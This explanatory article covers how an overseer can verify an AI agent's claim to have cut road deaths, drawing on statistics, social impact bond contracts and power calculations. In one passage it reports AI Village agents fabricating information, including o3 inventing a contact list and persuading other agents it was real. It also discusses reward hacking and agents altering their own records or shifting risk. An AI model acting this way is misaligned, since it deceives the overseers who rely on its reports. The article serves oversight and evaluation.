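# How to verify that an AI agent really reduced deaths or disasters

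## What an overseer has to show before accepting the claim

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions over weeks, months or years with little step-by-step supervision. Most such agents now write software or do research, but a government could also give one a budget, access to traffic data and authority to order roadworks, and ask it to reduce road deaths. That goal would be an outcome target, which is a target defined as a change in the world, such as 20% fewer deaths, rather than an amount of work. After a year the agent would report its result to an overseer, the person or body (a ministry, say, or an insurer) that has to accept or reject the claim.

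The agent's claim has two parts, that fewer people died and that the agent caused the reduction. People have long made similar claims about speed cameras, medicines and police chiefs, so most of the overseer's methods come from statistics and policy evaluation. An agent adds further difficulties because it may have kept the records used to judge its success, and it will have taken more steps than anyone can review.

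### Why judge an agent by its outcomes

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions between its start and its completion. It also separates the agent itself, the model that chooses the next action, from its harness, the surrounding software that runs its tools, stores its memory and retries after failures. A supplier can replace either part partway through the year, so an overseer should know which combination of model and harness produced the result.

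The simplest reason to judge by outcomes is that the ministry wants fewer deaths, and values crossings and warning signs only as a means to that. A practical reason is that the agent's transcript may be too long for experts to review in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes agents that may work alone for days or weeks, delegate to hundreds of sub-agents and produce billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). In one run examined in the paper, an agent had to produce a single research manuscript. The run came to 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated. A year of managing roads would produce a much longer transcript, and expert reviewers would have no more time to read it.

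*Work Agents* (2026) defines work agents as systems with a delegated objective and an assessed result, however long they run. Some sellers of AI services charge by the result.

An overseer needs the outcome to settle whether lives were saved, and enough of the agent's record to find out how. Chen and colleagues observe that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by measuring the steps as well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan, tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks. Results varied substantially from run to run, and similar final scores concealed quite different weaknesses in how the agents had worked. One number at the end of a year is therefore thin evidence about what an agent did. The overseer still needs the outcome, because a record of sensible steps doesn't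 show that they saved anyone.

### An example region

In a hypothetical example, a region has averaged 40 road deaths a year over the past five years. Its government gives an AI agent a target of 32 or fewer, a 20% cut. In the agent's first year, the region records 31 deaths, and the agent reports success.

An *event* is one occurrence of what the target counts, in this case a death on the region's roads. Counting these deaths requires a rule, so suppose the region includes anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for the event, measured here by the miles residents drive. The *rate* is deaths divided by miles. If residents drive 4 billion miles a year and 40 people die, the rate is one death per 100 million miles. The *baseline* is the rate of events with which the overseer compares the agent's result, here 40 deaths a year.

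The number of deaths and the rate of deaths per mile can change by different amounts. Suppose that driving fell to 3.5 billion miles in the agent's year because fuel became expensive. At the old rate, we would expect 35 deaths in the region even if its roads were no safer. In that case, the number of deaths fell by 22.5%, but the rate fell by only 11%.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the agent. Nobody can observe it, and the baseline, which describes the past, is a good substitute only if nothing else would have changed. The number of lives the agent saved is the number of deaths in the counterfactual minus 31. If the region would have had 34 deaths without the agent, the agent saved three people, not nine.

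### Four rival explanations of the fall

Road deaths can fall by chance, because they vary from year to year even when the danger stays the same. If deaths occur independently and the true average remains 40, the Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events) gives an 8.6% chance of 31 or fewer, or about one year in twelve. The chance of 32 or fewer is 11.5%, so an agent that did nothing would meet its target about one year in nine. The real chance is somewhat higher, because a single crash can kill several people, which makes the yearly count vary more.

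Luck is a bigger problem when the government appoints the agent after an unusually bad year. If the region had turned to the agent because of a year with 52 deaths, the next year would probably have been better anyway. Statisticians call this tendency for unusually bad periods to be followed by more ordinary ones regression to the mean. To account for it, the overseer needs more data, from further years or several regions at once, and a baseline that was fixed beforehand and not taken from the worst year. Later counts should stay in the low thirties if the agent has made the roads safer, and drift back towards 40 if it was lucky.

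Each year in the example region happens only once, so it can't be rerun the way software researchers can rerun a test. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each manage a simulated startup for a simulated year, and ran every model three times. Only three models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they began with.

Road deaths can fall for reasons other than the agent, such as better brakes, a recession that reduces traffic, or a new hospital trauma unit. According to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), road deaths fell 21% between 2011 and 2025, or about 1.7% a year, although the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. The midpoint of a five-year baseline is three years before the agent's year, so if a region merely followed the world trend, the expected number of deaths would be about 38, not 40.

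Other causes can also hide what an agent can do. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents with their own computers and email accounts share a chat and pursue real-world goals. In 2025, they raised about $2,000 for charity. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that much more capable agents raised $510 a year later, mainly because fewer people were following along. Anyone judging by the money alone would have wrongly concluded that the later agents were less capable.

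To separate the agent's effect from other causes, the overseer needs to compare regions that have the agent with similar regions that don't, over the same months. If the agent had a real effect, a gap should open between the two groups after it starts work, and the gap should be largest on the roads where it acted. Randomly choosing which regions get the agent is better still, because any differences between the groups at the outset are then due to chance.

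Some other changes that reduce deaths are introduced together with the AI, and a comparison between regions can't separate their effects from the AI's. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a warning system for deteriorating patients in 11 American hospitals. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. But the hospitals had also trained their staff and set up automatic calls to rapid response teams, and one of the study's senior authors credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself. Even if the drop in deaths is real, it may be unclear how much of it the AI caused.

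The count of 31 deaths may be too low. A data feed may have failed for a month, someone may have moved borderline cases into another category, such as suicide or a heart attack at the wheel, or the agent may have made the number up. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports 64 cases in which agents expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so, inventing web addresses or actions they had never taken. In another episode, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a contact list of 93 people and persuaded the other agents that it was real, which derailed the group for eight hours. Reward hacking, in which an AI system games the score that people train or judge it on, is a broader form of this problem.

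The overseer is testing the agent's own report, so that report cannot count as evidence for the claim. The overseer should take the count from records the agent cannot alter, such as death certificates, hospital admissions and insurance claims. A real fall in deaths or disasters will appear in all of them, allowing for differences in definition. If the fall appears only in the agent's own records, the overseer has reason to reject the claim and investigate those records.

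**The risk may be hidden or postponed.** This explanation is the most awkward because the count can be accurate and the agent can have caused the fall, yet people may be no safer. The agent might have sent heavy lorries over the border, so that the deaths occur in the next region. It might have paid for speed enforcement by cancelling bridge inspections. Or it might have routed every coach through one tunnel, preventing some small crashes but creating a slight chance of a fire that kills sixty people. Harm from disasters often has a heavy tail, meaning a few very large events account for much of the total, so one quiet year is weak evidence about the risk of such events.

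To check whether the agent moved harm elsewhere or postponed it, an overseer has to look beyond the targeted figure to deaths in neighbouring regions, other kinds of injury, maintenance backlogs, and any work the agent dropped to free up resources. Following up after the agent's contract ends also helps. If the agent made roads safer without shifting risk elsewhere or into the future, the neighbours' figures and the state of the bridges will be no worse than before. Some postponed risks won't show in any count for decades, so the overseer must also inspect structures such as bridges directly.

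The four explanations can all hold at once. The long-term trend might explain two of the nine missing deaths, luck three and the region next door one, which leaves three for the agent. Bad luck can also hide a real benefit. If an agent truly cut the danger by a fifth, a bad winter could still bring 38 deaths, and an overseer who rejected the agent because of that winter would lose a system that saves about eight lives a year.

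### Where the question stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no overseer appears to have published a verdict on a general-purpose agent with a target for reducing deaths or disasters, though a company or an agency may have tried this privately. The closest public cases each lack something.

The AI Village has tried a similar instruction. In October 2025 its organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports, in a summary written by an AI model, that over 12 days the agents built a tool for checking eligibility for welfare benefits and emailed more than 50 charities. They gained no users and received one polite refusal. Judging the result took no statistics, because there was no apparent effect to explain. Agents have improved a great deal since, and the Village now has 27 of them running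 eight hours a day. But a target for deaths needs years, and each Village goal still lasts only one to three weeks, according to Kozobarich (2026) in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

*Dubai motorists to face less traffic and get faster RTA services* (Saseendran) reports that Dubai's transport authority announced a strategy in November 2026 to move half of its operations and services to agentic AI over two and a half years. One target is to cut accidents involving newly licensed drivers by 10 to 20%. This target covers accidents rather than deaths, applies to the whole authority rather than any one agent, and has no result yet. In the private sector, FleetOwner's *Motive launches Agents to prevent fleet safety risks and downtime* (2026) covers the October launch of agents that contact truck drivers and open maintenance work orders. These agents are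 too new to have a full year of collision data.

Speed is the usual measure in disaster work. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, report that Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15. Stevens (2026), in *Agentic AI helps Prosper Global speed crisis research*, describes a multi-agent system that lets aid analysts start their research sooner. Earlier warnings and faster research ought to save lives, but only if somebody acts on them, and an overseer would want to know how many lives were saved.

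So the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Medical AI has the best evidence on cause and effect, because researchers have run randomised trials of it and measured deaths. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, in which 0.55% of patients died in units with a machine-learning warning system and 0.95% in units without one. An effect that large is not typical. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies of AI advice in live use. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was randomised. It covered 15,965 patients in Taiwan, of whom 3.6% died within 90 days when their doctors received an AI warning and 4.3% when they did not.

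In this literature, the system most like a general-purpose agent is a language model that advised clinicians in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it. Expert reviewers rated the assisted group's notes and treatment plans as better, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of that group's patients, compared with 2.0% of the other group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. An overseer therefore could not safely conclude that the model did slight harm from the raw percentages, or that it clearly succeeded from the quality of the notes. Six of the 9,691 enrolled patients died. Simulations after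 the trial indicated that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

All these medical systems do one fixed job, and hospital staff record the deaths. None of the systems chooses its own methods for a year or can alter the register, so they are a poor guide to false counts and displaced risk. Driverless cars, especially Waymo's, provide data on many events, with exposure measured in miles, but a car company is responsible for its own vehicles, while the region's agent would have to change how other people drive. Human institutions under pressure to hit a number are a better guide to manipulation. They include contractors on pay-for-success contracts, whose payment depends on a measured outcome. People in such institutions have colleagues who can expose them, and they fear for their careers, but it is unclear how much of that restraint carries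 over to an agent. Tests of software agents fill part of the gap by showing how AI systems behave when a score is at stake, but they can simulate a year in an afternoon and involve no real deaths.

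## Writing the target and the payment terms in advance

The example region's government could have written its target like this:

> The agent will reduce road deaths in the region by 20%. If it succeeds, its supplier will receive $6 million.

That wording is open to dispute once 31 deaths have been recorded and $6 million depends on the count. Suppose two more people died of their injuries seven weeks after a crash, and a doctor attributed a third death, a collapse at the wheel, to a heart attack. Counting those three brings the total to 34, and the agent has missed the target. The supplier might then point out that the region had 44 deaths the previous year, and that 20% below 44 is about 35. All these readings are defensible, and by then everyone arguing over them knows which ones lead to payment.

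The remedy is pre-specification, in which the parties agree in writing on the definitions, the comparison and the payment rule before anyone can see the result. Medical researchers routinely do this before a trial. It matters at least as much with an AI agent, because an agent that has to interpret "road deaths" for itself may choose whichever meaning is easiest to satisfy.

Most practical experience comes from pay-for-success contracts. In one kind, the social impact bond, private investors fund the work first and get their money back with a return if it succeeds. Four schemes are especially useful: one for men leaving Peterborough prison in England, one for teenagers in New York's Rikers Island jail, one for preschool children in Utah, and England's Troubled Families programme. The people who ran them had to settle the same questions as the region, although none of the schemes aimed to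 prevent deaths.

### Which deaths count, and on which roads

A window longer than the region's 30 days would catch more deaths but delay the result. *Lessons learned from the planning and early implementation* (Disley, Rubin and colleagues, 2011) describes the same trade-off with reoffending at Peterborough. The parties there counted offences that a man committed within 12 months of his release, and gave the courts another six months to convict him. Gathering a group of 1,000 released men would also take almost two years, so investors could expect their first payment three to four years after investing. In the region, someone hurt on 31 December can still die within the window in late January, and a coroner may need months to settle the cause. The contract therefore needs a date on which the count closes.

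The parties also have to choose a unit. At Peterborough they counted each man's reconvictions, not just whether he had any, because a yes-or-no measure could have encouraged staff to concentrate on the men least likely to reoffend. The region has to choose between deaths and fatal crashes. If it counts deaths, a single coach accident with 12 victims can decide the year's result, but if it counts crashes, that accident counts the same as any other fatal one.

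The contract should also specify whose deaths count. Taking part in the Peterborough scheme was voluntary, but the contract covered all the men leaving the prison after short sentences, including those who refused help. An official in the prison and probation service told Disley and colleagues that counting only participants would have distorted the result, because staff would have ended up working with the men who were easiest to engage. Counting men who received no help dilutes any effect. Even so, the region should count deaths on every public road, including those the agent never worked on. Otherwise the supplier could choose its roads after seeing where people had died.

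Even a simple rule about who belongs in the group can be misapplied. Peterborough prison gave some incorrect data to Social Finance, the organisation that had raised the investors' money, so the scheme worked with 42 men who did not qualify and missed 41 who did. In *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, the official assessment of the first group of men, Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014) advised against including the 42. They declined to rule on the 41 because they saw that as a dispute about the contract. Agreeing the sample and obtaining the data took 11 months.

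The definition of the group could also have decided whether investors received an early payment. Under the original rule, a man who left another prison and later served a short sentence at Peterborough counted in the Peterborough group. These men had already gone back to prison once, so they tended to raise the group's reconvictions. A later review proposed assigning each man to the first prison he left during the period. *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Dorsett, 2017) tested both rules on the second group of men. The estimated fall in reconvictions was 6.7% under the original rule and 12.7% under the proposed one. The contract's threshold for early payment was 10%. Dorsett used a slightly different set of comparison prisons from the official assessors, so these estimates don't replace the official ones. The difference between the two estimates is also small enough to be chance, but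 a payment rule with a fixed threshold doesn't account for that.

The Ministry of Justice adopted the new rule for the second group in a way that others could copy. Independent reviewers recommended the change before anyone had calculated the second result. The analysts then chose the comparison prisoners from a dataset without reoffending records, and the ministry left the first result unchanged. A contract that runs for years will probably need a similar change. The parties should agree at the start who can approve one, and those people should not see the outcome data until they have decided.

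### What to compare the deaths with

A fixed baseline of 40 deaths is simple, but it rewards the supplier for anything else that makes the roads safer. The Utah contract had a similar flaw. In 2013, Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend up to $7 million to send children from low-income families in Salt Lake County to preschool. Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, who helped create the design, describe it in *Investing in Our Future*. Each child took a picture vocabulary test on entry. The designers classed children as at high risk of needing special education later if they scored at least two standard deviations below the national average, as about 3% of all children do. For every year up to sixth grade that such a child went without special education, investors would receive 95% of the state's extra funding for a special education pupil. That funding was $2,607 a year for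 the first group of children.

The first group had 595 children, and the test flagged 110 of them, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Social impact bonds for early childhood education in Utah*. Only one of the 110 needed special education in kindergarten. Investors received payment for the other 109. *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't* (Spencer, 2018) puts Goldman's payout at $260,000.

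There was no comparison group, so the payment formula credited preschool whenever a flagged child stayed out of special education. The designers had assumed that 95% of these children would be at risk of failing at school and of being referred for assessment, which is a much weaker claim than that 95% would end up in special education. They did without a comparison group because the state couldn't identify children who had never been to preschool, and because the main aim was to get children off a waiting list and into a classroom.

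Nine early-education experts reviewed the result for The New York Times and found irregularities that seemed to have led Goldman and the state to overstate the effect significantly. The Centre for Public Impact quotes one researcher who called it "kind of ridiculous" to assume that all these children would have gone into special education. K-12 Dive, a trade publication, adds that schools don't usually use this test to predict who will need special education. Language may be part of the explanation, because pupils in the main school district speak nearly 200 languages at home, and a four-year-old who has heard little English will do badly on an English vocabulary test even without a disability.

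The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, defended the contract in *A Social Impact Bond without the Impact*. It accepted that some of the children might have improved anyway, but argued that the measure was good enough for its purpose. Rigorous studies had already shown that good preschools reduce the need for special education. The contract also capped the investors' return at five percentage points above the municipal borrowing rate, which limited how much the public could overpay. Investors would lose money if more than half the children needed special education.

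CGD also reports that experts expected about a third of such low scorers to need special education at some point. On that estimate, preschool could have prevented at most about 37 placements among the 110 children, but investors were paid for 109. The cap does limit the damage. But CGD's case rests largely on the earlier studies, which gave Utah good reason to think that preschool worked. No general-purpose agent has a comparable record on road deaths, so the region would be relying on the contract's own measurement to find out whether the agent works at all.

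Later data suggest that the Utah programme may well have helped. Dubno and colleagues report that from kindergarten to second grade, schools placed a smaller share of the flagged children in special education than of Utah's low-income children in general. From third to sixth grade the rates were similar, although the flagged children had started at higher risk. The two populations differ in too many ways to tell how much of this was due to preschool. Investors in the second and third groups of children reached their maximum returns of 7.26% and 7.19% before the payment period ended.

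At Peterborough and Rikers, payment depended on an estimate of how participants differed from similar people outside the programme. The Peterborough assessors matched each man with ten from other prisons of similar age and criminal record. At Rikers, the programme gave 16- to 18-year-olds a course of therapy meant to improve their decisions. Evaluators from the Vera Institute of Justice first tried assigning teenagers at random to housing units with or without the therapy, but the jail moved about 40% of them to other units. *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program* (Parsons, Weiss and Wei, 2016) therefore compared the teenagers with similar ones from 2006 to 2010. The evaluators also used 19-year-olds, who were too old for the programme, to adjust for other changes in the city. The teenagers spent an average of 37.2 days back in jail in the year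 after release, against an expected 35.4. The difference could have been chance, so the evaluators concluded that the programme had no effect.

Before the Peterborough results came in, the assessors tested their method on men released in 2008, two years before the programme started. Jolliffe and Hedderman report that the Peterborough men in this test averaged 1.64 reconvictions and the matched men 1.71. The method therefore showed a reduction of about 4% when there was no programme to cause it. That may have been chance, but it is half the size of the reduction that the assessors later found in the first group. The region could run the same test with little effort by applying its formula to a few years before the agent arrived. If the formula shows five lives saved per year in that period, the parties should fix it before they sign.

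### Who keeps the records and who decides

In Utah, only the evaluator knew which children the test had flagged, so teachers, parents, the school district and the investors could not keep a particular child out of special education to earn a payment. Each year, the state board of education sent the evaluator placement records with identification numbers instead of names. However, the evaluator, Mark Innocenti of Utah State University, had helped to develop the financial model whose results he then assessed, and he co-wrote *Investing in Our Future* with two others. It would be better to appoint an evaluator who had no part in writing the target.

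The ministry chose the Peterborough assessors by competitive tender, with Social Finance's approval, and they took their reconviction data from the Police National Computer. However, the ministry, which would have to pay if the scheme succeeded, removed ineligible prisoners from the data before handing it over. The assessors could not report how many it had excluded. Reviewers later tried to reproduce the 8.4% reduction for the first group and got 2.6%. According to Dorsett, that gap could also be due to chance, and the reviewers did not have the original computer code. An overseer can avoid this problem by having both sides deposit the code with a third party before the start and asking a second analyst to run it before anyone pays.

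The Troubled Families programme had much weaker checks. From 2012, central government paid English councils up to £4,000 for each family they "turned around", which roughly meant that the children were attending school and there was less crime and antisocial behaviour, or that an adult had found lasting work. The councils chose the families, judged whether they had improved and claimed the money. By 2015 the government was reporting success with about 99% of nearly 120,000 families. In an independent evaluation published in 2016, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research compared these families with similar ones outside the programme and found no clear effect on crime, school attendance or employment.

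Both findings can be true, because councils picked families who were going through a bad time, and many such families would have recovered without help. A more favourable 2019 evaluation, of the programme's second phase, found that about a third fewer children went into care than in a matched comparison group, and that fewer adults went to prison. That suggests the later programme did some good, but the 99% figure still isn't evidence of the programme's effect, because it counted families who improved for any reason.

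An agent that counted the deaths on its own roads would be in the same position as the councils. In the region, coroners should decide why each person died, and the national statistics office should count the deaths. The evaluator should receive the same fee whatever the result.

### A threshold or a sliding scale

The simplest payment rule is a threshold, where the supplier receives full payment if 32 people die and nothing if 33 do. The Peterborough contract had two thresholds. Investors would receive an early payment if reconvictions fell by at least 10% in any one group of about 1,000 men, and a final payment if they fell by at least 7.5% across all the groups combined. The ministry's analysts chose these figures as the smallest reductions they could expect to distinguish from chance in groups of 1,000 and 3,000 men. If a reduction met its threshold, the ministry would pay a fixed sum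 for each reconviction avoided, up to a cap.

The 936 men in the first group had 1,330 reconvictions, or 1.42 each, compared with 1.55 for the matched men. This 8.4% reduction earned no payment, though about two dozen fewer reconvictions would have triggered one. The second group's reduction was closer to the target, at 9.74%, but also earned nothing. The two groups together showed a reduction of 9.0%, which passed the lower threshold, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*. Investors got their money back plus a return of 3% a year, according to Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017).

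The plan included a third group, but in 2014 the government was introducing compulsory supervision for all short-sentence prisoners, so it paid an ordinary fee for the third group and based the final verdict on the first two. The analysts had chosen the 7.5% threshold for 3,000 men, and with about 2,000, a lucky result was more likely to meet it. The region's contract should specify what happens to the threshold if the agent's trial is cut short, for example by a new national speed limit.

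The Rikers contract used more steps. Rudd, Nicoletti and colleagues (2013), in *Financing Promising Evidence-Based Programs*, give the schedule for a loan of $9.6 million:

| Reduction in days back in jail | Payment by the city |
|---|---|
| Less than 8.5% | Nothing |
| 8.5% | $4.8 million |
| 10% | $9.6 million |
| 11% | $10.1 million |
| 13% | $10.4 million |
| 16% | $10.9 million |
| 20% or more | $11.7 million |

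Most of the money still depended on a narrow range of measured effects. A rise from 8.4% to 10% was worth $9.6 million to the investor, while a further rise to 20% was worth only $2.1 million. Rudd and colleagues concluded that sharp drops like this deter investors, and that governments would probably have to smooth them out or find a charity to absorb the risk. At Rikers, Bloomberg Philanthropies guaranteed much of the loan.

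The details of the payment schedule made no difference in the end, because the programme had no effect. The city paid nothing and the programme closed in August 2015. Goldman had invested $7.2 million by then and lost $1.2 million, with Bloomberg's guarantee covering the other $6 million, according to Goldman Sachs' *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond*. This was a good result for the public, because the city learned that a promising idea didn't work there while the investor and a charity bore the cost.

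A threshold causes more trouble when the result is close. If the region has had 32 deaths by mid-December, $6 million depends on the next one, and the supplier has a strong incentive to attribute it to another cause, such as a heart attack. If there have been 38, the money is already lost and the contract gives the supplier no reason to prevent a 39th. The agent has no use for money, but its supplier will probably instruct it to pursue whatever the contract rewards. A threshold can also penalize good work, since an agent that had truly cut the danger by a fifth would still miss the target in more than four years out of ten.

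On a sliding scale, the supplier might receive the same sum for each death by which the year's total falls below 40, so no single death would decide the whole payment. But the government would also pay when deaths fell by chance, and the supplier would pay nothing back when they rose by chance. If deaths follow the Poisson distribution around a true average of 40, an agent that did nothing would get credit for about 2.5 lives a year on average. Paying once every three years, based on the three-year total, reduces this to about 1.5 a year because good and bad years partly cancel out. The government can reduce it further by starting the scale below the expected number of deaths.

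### A better version of the target

With these choices made, the region's target becomes much longer:

> The target covers every death within 30 days of a crash on a public road in the region, if the crash happens between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029. It excludes suicides and deaths that a coroner attributes to illness, and the same rule applies in the comparison regions. The formula and code in the annex calculate the expected number of deaths from eight named comparison regions that have no agent. Both parties have tested the code on the years 2022 to 2026. The national statistics office counts the deaths from death certificates and coroners' findings, which the supplier and the agent cannot alter. The count closes on 30 June 2030. An evaluator approved by both parties runs the code and decides the result for a fixed fee. The evaluator must approve any change to these terms before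 seeing the deaths it would affect. Payment rises evenly from zero when deaths are 10% below the expected number to $18 million when they are 25% below it.

Suppose the expected number of deaths over the three years is 120. The supplier receives nothing if there are 108 or more, $1 million for each death below 108, and the full $18 million if there are 90 or fewer. If random variation in the yearly counts were the only uncertainty, a supplier whose agent did nothing would collect about 4% of the full sum on average, and one whose agent cut the danger by a fifth would collect about 60%. Under the original one-year threshold, those figures would be about 12% and 55%. The three-year version therefore pays less for an agent that does nothing and more for one that works, although errors in the expected number would reduce this advantage.

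The supplier still has to wait three and a half years for its money, which only a large company could afford. The government could pay the running costs as they arise and make only a bonus depend on the result. It could also bring in investors, as at Peterborough, where the organisations doing the work received their money up front. The parties would also want to hold back part of the payment in case the agent has only postponed some of the danger.

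The other difficulty is finding eight comparison regions that will go without an agent for three years. If the agent seems to work, their governments will want one too. The contract should include a rule for dropping a region that gets its own agent, or the supplier and the government will each argue for whichever set of regions suits them.

### Why AI companies can already sell by result

AI companies have started to sell some services on similar terms. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support conversation. Salesforce and many other suppliers are moving toward similar pricing.

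These contracts also depend on the definition of a resolved case. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, has charged for a case when the customer says the answer helped, and also when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Its competitor Zendesk has waited for a conversation to go quiet and then had a language model judge whether the AI had solved the problem. A customer who gives up could count as a success under Intercom's rule and a failure under Zendesk's. Under Intercom's rule, as under the Utah formula, the seller can earn money when something doesn't happen, such as a second request for help or a placement in special education.

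In customer service, the buyer can tolerate an imperfect definition because mistakes are soon noticed. A company with 10,000 AI conversations a month can have its staff read a random sample of 400. If the AI solved 70% of all cases, the share solved in the sample will usually be within five percentage points of that figure. The company can also check whether the same customers complain again the following week. If the definition is too generous, the buyer can renegotiate it or change supplier after overpaying for a month or two. The counterfactual is also fairly clear, since a member of staff would otherwise have had to answer.

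Road deaths lack all of these advantages. The region has about 40 a year, and an auditor can't sample the deaths that the agent prevented, because nobody can identify the people who would have died. Under the three-year contract, the government would learn whether its definition worked about once every three and a half years, while a customer service manager could correct a definition every month. This makes it very tempting to pay for reductions in something more frequent, such as speeding or near misses, which only helps if those measures fall when deaths do.

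## Working out how many events a verdict needs

Before giving up on deaths as a measure, the overseer should work out how long a verdict based on them would take. In the example region it would take years, and the wait depends almost entirely on how many people die there, however much other data the agent collects.

### How much a yearly count varies by chance

The Poisson distribution, which assumes independent events at a steady average rate, suits road deaths because residents make millions of trips, each with a tiny risk. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k deaths in a year is

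P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of 40, even the likeliest counts, 39 and 40, have a probability of only 6.3% each. Adding the probabilities of every count from 0 to 32 gives the 11.5% chance that an agent with no effect meets the target.

The variance of a Poisson count (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. For the region, that is 6.3 deaths, and about 95% of years would have between 28 and 52 deaths. A cut of eight deaths is therefore not much larger than the ordinary difference between one year and the next. If an agent lowers the average from 40 to 32, the region will still have 33 or more deaths in about 45% of years, because the target equals the new average.

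Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Some crashes kill several people, and an icy winter raises the danger on every road at once. Statisticians usually handle this with the negative binomial distribution, which lets the underlying rate change from year to year. If the variance is double the mean, a useless agent meets the target about 20% of the time instead of 11.5%. A working agent still misses it about 45% of the time, so with the extra variation, meeting the target is weaker evidence that the agent works.

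Planners can easily underestimate overdispersion. In *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates*, Chen, Röver and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 asthma trials that counted patients' attacks. They write the variance as the mean × (1 + φ × the mean), and their best estimate of φ was 1.53, with a plausible range from 0.60 to 2.83. The designers of NAVIGATOR, a later asthma trial, had assumed 0.417. By the paper's formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a halving of attacks needs about 70 patients per group if φ is 0.417 and about 105 if it is 1.53.

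For the region, a φ of 0.025 would double the variance. The overseer can't tell from the region's own five-year record whether that is the true value, because even if deaths followed the Poisson distribution exactly, the ratio of variance to mean over five years could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 2.8. The overseer would do better to estimate φ from many similar regions.

### How long it takes to detect a 20% cut

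Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. They also limit the chance of a false positive, which here means crediting an agent that had no effect. A conventional limit is 2.5%, half of the 5% allowed in a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction.

To meet that limit after one year, the overseer would have to require 27 or fewer deaths, and the recorded 31 is too many. But an agent that truly cut the danger by a fifth would meet that requirement only about 22% of the time, so a one-year test would reject most such agents.

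More years help because the expected saving grows faster than the random variation. Over T years, the region expects 40T deaths without a working agent and 32T with one, a gap of 8T. The standard deviations are √(40T) and √(32T). For a 2.5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the gap has to cover 1.96 of the former and 0.84 of the latter:

8T = 1.96 × √(40T) + 0.84 × √(32T)

The solution is about 4.6 years. An overseer willing to accept 5% false positives would need about 3.6.

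This calculation treats the baseline of 40 as a known fact. In practice the overseer estimates it from past deaths, which also vary by chance. The asthma formula covers this case if we treat each year as a patient. With equally long periods before and after the agent starts, each has to last

(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.8)² × (1/40 + 1/32) = 8.9 years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same formulas show how much depends on the size of the effect:

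| True cut in deaths | Years needed, known baseline | Years before and again after, estimated baseline | The same, if φ is 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 37 | 73 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 8.9 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The region has only five years of past data, so the overseer would need about 23 years of results from the agent to reach 80% power. With less than four years of past data, the overseer could never reach 80% power, however long the agent ran. A longer baseline would shorten the wait, but roads and cars from 15 years ago are a poor guide to today's.

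Comparison regions supply more deaths from the same years. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008) describes a simple method used to compare two groups in a vaccine trial. If two groups of equal size face the same risk, each case is equally likely to come from either, like a coin toss. Suppose 31 people died in the agent's region and 40 in a similar region without an agent. A fair coin tossed 71 times gives 31 heads or fewer about 17% of the time, so this comparison would be weak evidence that the agent reduced deaths.

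Eight comparison regions of the same size would shorten the wait to about 5.4 years, if they differ only by chance. The improved contract, with eight regions and a three-year term, would give the overseer about a 55% chance of detecting a true 20% cut. That may be acceptable for deciding a payment, since the sliding scale doesn't require proof, but it's a weak basis for concluding that the agent works and should run every road in the country.

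### Why a larger dataset may add nothing

The number of sensor readings is a misleading measure of evidence when events are rare, though the supplier of an agent that manages roads could have billions of readings and might present them as overwhelming evidence. In *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025) simulated a measurement that averaged slightly higher in cases where an event had happened than in cases where it hadn't. When half the cases were events, the test's power to detect this difference soon came close to 100% as the dataset grew from 200 to 2,000 cases. When they held the number of events at 100 and added only non-events, the power levelled off well below that.

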